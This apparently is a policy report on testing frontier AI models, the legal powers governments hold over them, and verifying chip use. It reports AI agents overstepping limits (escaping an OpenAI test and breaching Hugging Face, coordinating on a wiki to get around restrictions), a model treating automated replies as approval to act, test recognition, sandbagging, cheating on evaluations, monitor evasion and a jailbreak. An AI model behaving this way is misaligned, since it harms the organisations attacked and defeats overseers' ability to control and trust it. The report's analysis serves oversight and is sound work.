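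The model often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This should worry a company that relies on its agents to ask before doing something dangerous, because an unclear answer can be enough to let them proceed.

Officials could reasonably conclude that GPT-6 Astra was more prone than its predecessors to this kind of misconduct under these conditions. But because AISI had chosen scenarios that resembled known incidents and had removed a safeguard, they could not infer that the model would attack someone in 29 percent of real tasks. AISI said only that it was "possible" the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

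OpenAI reached the more favourable conclusion that its Astra models are less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model can break restrictions less often overall but more often in some situations. AISI's narrower result is more relevant than the average to deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised on software, while OpenAI's may be more relevant to a decision about an ordinary customer service agent.

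OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. AISI says of its own method that past incidents helped it look for known kinds of failure, but that finding new kinds remains an open problem.

### Models that recognise tests

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that believes its actions are real.

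Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests. It misbehaves at rate *a* in tests it recognises and at rate *q* otherwise. The testers measure

*m* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

If the model recognises half its tests and always behaves well in those, then *r* is 0.5, *a* is zero and the measured rate is half the true one. A measured rate of 10 percent would mean 20 percent in real use. If 100 runs produced a clean record, only about 50 of them would be informative, so the true rate could be near 6 percent.

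A test can also overstate how often a model would attack a real target. A model that recognises a simulation may be more willing to attack, as a person may shoot someone in a video game. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-6 Astra recognised half the simulations behind its 29.2 percent attack rate. Its rate in the other half would be 58.4 percent if it never attacked in the ones it recognised, but only 8.4 percent if it attacked in 50 percent of them. The same measurement could therefore support very different decisions, depending on how the model behaves when it recognises a simulation.

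Testers can try to measure *r* by showing a model transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which are which. A model that does no better than chance probably can't tell them apart, unless it is hiding the ability. Testers can also make the tests more realistic, but this is difficult because small details reveal that a test is a test. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sealed environment that the institute had tried to disguise. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

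Models may also mistake real people and organisations for part of a test. In July 2026 some agents in AISI's own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations, and AISI could not tell how far the agent whose actions were most serious had recognised that its targets were real, according to the technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

Test recognition also weakens tests of ability, because a model can sandbag (deliberately underperform) selectively only if it can detect when it is being tested. In late 2025 AISI ran a game in which one team created models that sandbagged and another tried ten methods of catching them. Progress in detecting sandbagging would make a finding that a model cannot do something much more credible.

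Cheating causes the reverse problem, because a high score may partly reflect a shortcut in the test. AISI found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did before they can report its score. Each record can run to tens of millions of tokens, so AISI has released software to help people find the passages that need close attention.

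### Tests that are too easy for the newest models

Testers track progress over several years using *time horizons*. They estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

Measuring a model's time horizon works only if some tasks are too hard for the model. AISI's collection has just six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token cap, so AISI knows that the model's limit lies beyond the longest tasks, but not how far. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons.

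METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, has the same difficulty. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate to be at least 16 hours, and warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A law that applied to models with a horizon of at least 40 hours would be unenforceable today, because nobody can reliably show that a model has reached that threshold.

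Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build. Timing five experts on each of 20 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours of skilled labour. The tasks could also be out of date before they are ready. The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build, and AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling in slightly less time than that. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

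A test that every new model passes can still provide useful measurements. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100 percent on Zero Energy, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours for the older model to 15.4 for the newer one, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. Cheaper attacks may matter more to defenders than a higher success rate, because more criminals can afford them.

Human difficulty labels are another weak point. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a private company's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so what is difficult for people evidently differs from what is difficult for models. An official who saw only the zero for "Elite" would also judge the model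 very differently from one who saw only its perfect record on Zero Energy.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Models usually write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. Testers read it to learn why a model did something. AISI learned this way that GPT-6 Astra had sometimes treated a reply as approval while suspecting that no person had written it. Companies also use a second model to read an agent's reasoning and actions as it works, and to stop the agent before it does harm.

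This source of evidence is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI acknowledges that, under adversarial conditions, its Astra models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. The evidence for this so far comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try to evade them. It has seen no evidence that the models hide their reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text.

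A suspicious passage in a model's reasoning is still good evidence that something is wrong. But an innocent-looking record is weaker evidence of good behavior than it used to be, so officials should look for other evidence, such as what the model did to the computers it was using, before relying on it.

### From the test to real use

Even a perfect score on a realistic range may not hold in the real world. Zero Energy differed from a real company in some ways that raise the result and others that lower it.

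| Condition of the test | What it does to the result |
|---|---|
| No security team watched or responded | Makes an attack look easier than it would be against a well-defended company |
| The router gave models early access | Makes the whole attack look easier |
| One set of Windows protections was off | Makes the attack look easier |
| Safeguards were off | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do, but not what a thief with the weights could do |
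| The network had no careless users or neglected old systems | Makes the attack look harder than it would be against many companies |
| No human guided the model, and the budget could have been larger | Understates what a skilled attacker could achieve with it |

Officials can't add these up to get one corrected score, so they have to ask which conditions matter for their decision. If they are deciding whether to sell the model with its safeguards on, the result overstates the danger, unless attackers can get around the safeguards. If they are deciding how carefully OpenAI should guard the weights, a test without safeguards is the right one.

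For a bank with a round-the-clock security team, the test's main limitation is that it had no defenders. The test conditions are closer to those of a small company with nobody watching its network at night. Haigh noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

### Safety cases

In all these tests, outsiders look for danger, and the model goes on sale if they don't find enough of it in time. A *safety case* instead requires the developer to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe in a particular setting. If the evidence is missing, the case fails, so the developer bears the consequences of uncertainty rather than the public.

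AISI started work on safety cases for AI in 2024. Its first template covered "inability" arguments, in which a developer shows that a model lacks the skills to cause serious harm. The developer would list the ways an attacker could use the model, choose tasks that represent each one, and show that the model fails them even after a strong effort to elicit its abilities. This is the simplest kind of safety case, and probably the most convincing when it works. A developer can no longer make this argument about cyberattacks for the two Astra models.

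A developer could then argue that its safeguards stop people from using the dangerous skill. AISI published an example of such an argument in 2025. If safeguards block 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. The developer would have to show that it bans attackers long before they reach 300 attempts. It would also have to deal with methods that work every time. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds general ways around the best-defended systems.

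The developer might also argue that the model is under control, because monitors would catch it before it did damage, or that it is trustworthy and wouldn't try. The first argument depends on monitors that keep working as models become harder to monitor. The second depends on tests that the model can't recognise, or interpretability good enough to check its intentions directly. None of these is available at the standard a regulator would want for a very capable model. Research on sandbagging, monitoring and test recognition would therefore make it possible both to write safety cases and to check them.

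Critics can fairly object that a developer will choose the evidence that suits it. Other industries have had this problem. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was already safe.

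A regulator can guard against this by paying a separate team to attack the argument and repeating a few of the developer's tests itself. It also needs the raw results, including failed runs, because a company that reports only its best 100 runs out of 1,000 can make almost any model look safe.

A standard can also be impossible to meet. No developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause serious harm, so a law that demanded proof would in effect ban such models. A workable rule would state how much risk is acceptable for each use. A developer might need strong evidence to give a model unsupervised access to a power grid, but much weaker evidence to let it summarise documents on an isolated computer.

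A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer only if someone has the authority to reject it. If the developer can release the model regardless of what reviewers conclude, the safety case functions only as a more detailed system card.

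## Checking which legal powers exist to act on a finding

If government testers find that a new AI model can break into hospital networks on its own, a minister may want to see the developer's own test results, keep the model off the market or stop the developer from using it internally. Whether the minister has the legal power to do any of this depends on the country, and often on whether the model is already on sale.

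The table shows the powers in force in December 2026, and New York's, which begin on 1 January 2027. "Partly" means a power covers only some cases or comes from a law with a different purpose. "By consent" means the company can refuse, and "contested" means lawyers disagree about whether the power exists.

| | Demand information | Test the model | Require incident reports | Reach internal deployment | Stop a release | Stop training | Withdraw a released model | Fine |
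|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| US (federal) | Partly | By consent | No | Contested | Contested | No | Contested | Partly |
| California | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| New York | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| UK | Partly | By consent | Partly | By consent | No | No | Partly | Partly |
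| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No government in the table has a legal power designed to stop a training run. Only the EU and China have clear authority to order a released model off the market.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026.

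The EU AI Act gives the European Commission escalating powers over AI developers. Under Article 91, the Commission's AI Office can send a developer a binding request for documents, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the office test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model.

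According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million. The act doesn't require developers to get approval before launching a model, so the Commission can stop a release only if it learns of the danger in time.

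So far the Commission has only asked questions. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first binding requests. It asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models on the market. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which of the incidents had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did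 not know what their agents were doing.

An incident on a German website shows how that can happen. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a site for software developers, to store results, leave hints for later agents and, in some cases, try to get around their own restrictions. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). By early September the Commission had an incident report from OpenAI, but it would not say when the report had arrived.

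The Commission also has few people to use its powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Britain's AISI has about three times as many technical staff but no power to compel anyone.

### American federal law

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, although several pending bills would create reporting duties and stop powers. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over information and can sue them for deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. Those powers may help after a company has misled the public about a model's safety, but they don't create a system for testing models or approving releases.

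The government mostly relies on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI risk, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

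### How Washington took Claude Mythos offline

The government went well beyond cooperation on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and was on general sale.

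The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Before the launch, American officials, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff had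 spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

Officials may have known more than they told the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found weaknesses in the model, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with the government before the order. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* adds that officials reportedly feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

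Jeffrey Kessler runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. He told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done that evaluation, he named CAISI, the American testing centre. Transformer, however, had found little sign that the centre's results affected the decision. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing those results.

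After two weeks of daily talks, Commerce let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for these trusted partners, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Sources disagree on when the remaining restrictions ended. Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation* dates the full restoration of both models to 1 July, but S&P Global still described the reversal as partial in mid-July.

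### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They are much harder to apply to an AI model that people use over the internet.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to all foreign nationals, so it would also have stopped a Canadian accountant from using Fable. The letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential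 to national security.

A larger problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner the model's weights would probably qualify. But a Fable customer only sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover.

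The government's best counterargument is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers let a foreign laboratory copy the model's abilities, access could resemble a slow release of the technology. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

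Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make something else on the control list. That theory could cover instructions for building a restricted weapon. But the letter named the models themselves, not any particular kind of answer. Commerce could not use a control category for model weights because the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one.

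The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". On 23 June a legal technology company sued the government, arguing in part that the model's answers are information the state may not restrict in this way.

### The trouble with improvised powers

The order showed that the American government can take a leading model offline within hours, a power that a minister facing an attack on hospitals might want. But export law targets access by foreigners, so it gives officials no obvious way to stop an American criminal from using a dangerous model. Anthropic's global shutdown went further than the order required, and a company with better identity checks could have kept serving its American customers.

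The process also made mistakes more likely. Kessler confirmed that no other agency had conducted a review and argued that the rules didn't require one. The letter set no test for Anthropic to pass, and other developers could not tell what level of jailbreak resistance would keep their own models on sale. Anthropic argued that a ban on every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. That seems right, since no developer has perfect safeguards.

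Improvised power also makes "voluntary" cooperation less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June executive order. This threat may well get testers better access to new models, but it also gives officials a way to punish a company they dislike, with no published standard that a court could use to check them.

Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

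### Export controls on chips

Commerce has much clearer authority over chips, because a chip is a physical product that crosses a border. It can require a licence for each sale, refuse to grant one, or put a buyer on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to that buyer. These controls limit who can train a large model. They are a poor response to a finding that an existing model is dangerous, because its developer already has the chips.

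How much these powers achieve depends on whether officials use them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. As of July, the department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

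The department became more active in November, when it issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres and put seven Southeast Asian companies on the list. The bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but more inspectors won't change which sales its leaders approve.

### California, New York and Illinois

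California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

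The act lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own published framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, although the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

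New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law lets an official test a model or block its release.

Other state laws regulate how people use AI, regardless of what the underlying model can do. In Illinois, for example, employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate against workers, and nobody may offer AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist. An inspector enforcing those laws would have no reason to test whether a model can hack computer systems.

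The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a proposed federal framework and a draft agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The state laws therefore still stand, but companies can't be sure how long they will last.

### The UK and China

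The UK has no law that specifically regulates frontier models. Its data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data. Italy's data protection authority used a similar power in 2023 to force ChatGPT offline there for about a month. The UK media regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services that fail to deal with illegal content. But a model that can attack power stations may break neither data protection nor online safety law, in which case AISI can only warn the company and the government.

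China regulates AI services offered to the public. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect the service, demand an explanation of its training data, and suspend it for serious breaches. They can also have foreign services blocked. Separate rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

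The assessments focus on unlawful content, so a model could pass and still be capable of hacking. The measures also exempt companies and laboratories that don't offer their model to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could use a dangerous model internally without needing approval under the measures.

### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent reached the open internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software to the test machines. Agents then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

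METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas early accounts had suggested that they were trying to steal the answers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | An agent gets out of OpenAI's test environment |
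| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, publish reports |
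| Late August | The Commission sends its first binding requests to AI developers |
| 6 November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about incidents |

The public therefore learned of the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A duty to monitor those agents properly might have helped during those four days, but a duty to report could not have, because OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible.

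Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applied (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official took the view that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

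If the official is right, OpenAI had to report without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July, a week before the Commission could fine anyone for missing it.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's inquiry as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still called opening investigations a possible next step. The Commission has not announced any breach or penalty.

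In the United States, no federal law on AI required OpenAI to report the attack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without permission, but prosecutors would have to show that a person intended the break-in, and OpenAI's staff had apparently meant the agents to stay inside the test. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for negligence, which might have brought it compensation but wouldn't have stopped the agents.

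**The UK and China.** British computer crime law also depends on a person's intent, and AISI could only have asked OpenAI for information. If a Chinese company's agents had escaped in the same way, China's interim measures would not have covered the test itself. The rules on cybersecurity incidents would probably have required the Chinese network operator that was attacked to report it.

**California and New York.** New York's law could not have compelled disclosure, because it was not yet in force. For California the answer depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

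- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attack didn't kill or injure anyone and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last part could apply. That part excludes deception during a test designed to bring out that behaviour, but OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, and secretly coordinating through an unauthorised message board arguably deceives the developer. A prosecutor could have argued that OpenAI had to report by 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents. OpenAI could have replied that breaking out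 through a software flaw isn't deception, or that the attack didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

California's law therefore probably didn't require a report. Even a successful prosecutor would have obtained only a report to the state. The act keeps incident reports out of public records, so Hugging Face's customers would have learned nothing from it.

### The case that existing law is enough

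Some officials and companies believe governments already have the powers they need. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, objects especially to different rules in each state. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

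The companies' actions in the summer of 2026 are a better argument for this view. OpenAI let outside groups investigate its agents and publish what they found. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and disclosed three break-ins that its models had committed through weak passwords or unprotected systems. No American statute on AI required either company to do this. Ordinary law on negligence, fraud and computer crime also applies to AI companies, and a developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to be careful.

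The Mythos order also supports this view, because it shows how officials with a broad power can disrupt a product available to hundreds of millions of people without publishing their evidence. The Institute for Progress, which wants more government capacity, also warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

These are good reasons to keep new powers narrow, but less convincing reasons to have none. OpenAI explained its part in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had made the attack public, and outside researchers documented the agents on DseWiki. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported because no victim noticed. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. A government most needs its powers when a company doesn't want to cooperate, which is when a voluntary system works least well.

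### Missing powers and unused ones

Some gaps need new legislation:

- No government in the table can clearly order a company to stop a dangerous training run.
- American and British testers can't demand access to an unreleased model.
- Outside the EU, officials have little authority over a model that a company uses only internally. Within the EU, that authority is in dispute.
- California and New York don't require reports of near misses, in which agents escape but cause no serious harm.
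- The United States has no statutory process for suspending a released model, with published criteria and a right of appeal.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI, or for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Some governments may have arrangements they don't publish, so the true share could be higher.

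The other problems concern staffing, and new laws would not solve them. The Commission can already test models, but it needs enough evaluators to do so while also reading incident reports and company documents. California's emergency office needs people who can tell whether a company has missed something when the state collects reports on internal use, which it already has the power to do.

Some powers are hard to use because the technical means don't exist. An order to withdraw an open-weight model, for example, can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A company also can't report everything its agents do if it can't reliably trace them.

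Political will is harder to measure, since officials may have good reasons for not using a power. Commerce went months without adding a company to the Entity List, then added seven in one day after a scandal over chip sales. The Commission has not yet shown that it would order a leading American model off the European market, but it has had its strongest powers only since August, so it is too early to call its caution a failure. Civil society groups are already urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

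## Building tools to verify how AI chips are used

A government with the legal power to stop a dangerous training run might be afraid to use it while a rival country kept training. It can force its own companies to comply, and the Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action may be enough for now, without new technology. But no court can enforce compliance between two governments that distrust each other.

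Suppose the United States and China both promise not to train models above a certain size. Each would be safer if both kept the promise, but both know that either could gain an economic or military lead by breaking it alone. *Verification* means checking, without relying on trust, that a company or state uses its AI computing power as it says. It also helps a side that keeps its promise. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that it is hard to make a deal if you can't prove you are keeping it.

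Verification could cover many claims. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives examples such as which safety tests a developer ran, what the results were and how people use the model. Most technical proposals start with compute, because chips are the hardest part of AI development to hide. An engineer can email an algorithm or copy training data overnight, but a frontier training run needs a huge building full of chips that only a few factories can make.

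### How many chips a large training run needs

The number of chips in a training run is

*N* = *C* / (*R* × *T*)

where *C* is the total number of computing operations, *R* is the number of useful operations each chip does per second, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. Take a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then

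*N* = 5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000

Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cluster of roughly 500,000 chips that Anthropic uses to train and run its models.

These chips also need a lot of electricity. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a peak of 8.4 kilowatts for a server of eight H100s. At that rate, the 145,000 chips would draw about 152 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 125,000 American homes.

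A developer needs fewer chips if the chips are faster or the run is longer. Google's Ironwood chip has a peak speed of about 2.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so 63,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would be enough. If the run took a year, 40,000 of the slower chips could complete it.

Better training methods reduce the number much faster. The Institute for Progress thinks training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, which would let a developer reach the same ability a year later with a tenth of the computing or less. The table also shows a slower rate because nobody knows how fast efficiency would rise under an agreement that stopped the large experiments.

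| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples every year | Chips needed if it rises tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| 1 | 48,000 | 14,500 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 1,450 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 145 |

At the faster rate, a run that needs its own power station today would fit in one room three years from now. A limit of 5 × 10^26 operations would then allow far more capable models than it does now, so an agreement would have to lower the limit regularly. Verifiers would also have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

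These numbers are for someone who wants to match today's best models. Getting well ahead of those models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by Fithian and two Berkeley colleagues. Verification is therefore much better suited to stopping someone from secretly getting far ahead than to stopping someone from slowly catching up.

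### What verifiers could measure

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates locating chips from checking that known chips aren't being used for a large training run. Even perfect meters in every declared data centre would not detect a training run on 145,000 chips kept elsewhere.

| Method | What verifiers measure | What stays private | Maturity in late 2026 | Main weakness |
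|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Production, sales and position | Everything the chips compute | Sales records exist, but no full count | Chips sold before the count began |
| Power meters | Electric current over time | Data, code and weights | Laboratory prototypes | Disguised work, bad reference recordings |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a cluster | The content, if the device protects it | Designs on paper | Computers outside the tapped network |
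| Secure functions in chips | Which program a chip is running | The data it processes | Limited version on sale | Physical tampering by a state |
| Re-running a sample | Whether declared work gives the declared result | The content, if the re-run stays on site | Early research | Incomplete records |
| AI inspectors | Files and logs | Everything except the answer | Early research | Manipulation of the inspector |
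| Intelligence and satellites | Buildings, heat and shipments | Most of what happens inside | Agencies already have the tools | Small or scattered sites |
| Inference-only chips | The chip's design, at the factory | Everything the chip computes | A proposal, though related chips exist | Older chips that can still train |

### Counting and locating chips

A count of AI chips could begin at the factories that make them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the advanced lithography machines that print the best chips, and it relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to equip a chip factory in secret.

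*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit chip factories to check how many chips they make and what designs they use. Satellite images and electricity readings could confirm that a closed factory stays closed. Fithian adds that chips leave a long paper trail after the sale, because a business that hides $10 million of equipment from the tax office loses a large deduction.

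*The Closing Window* points out that existing chips are harder to account for because buyers around the world already have them. Suppose the manufacturers' records show 10 million chips and inspectors find 98 percent of them. The missing 200,000 would still be more than enough for the run in the example. Some will have broken or gone to small buyers, and the inspectors would have to find out how many.

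Chips could also help show where they are. If a chip answers a signal from a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signals cannot travel faster than light. The answer doesn't reveal what the chip is working on. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the Institute for Progress supports, would require location checks that protect privacy, mainly to prevent smuggling.

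### Metering electricity

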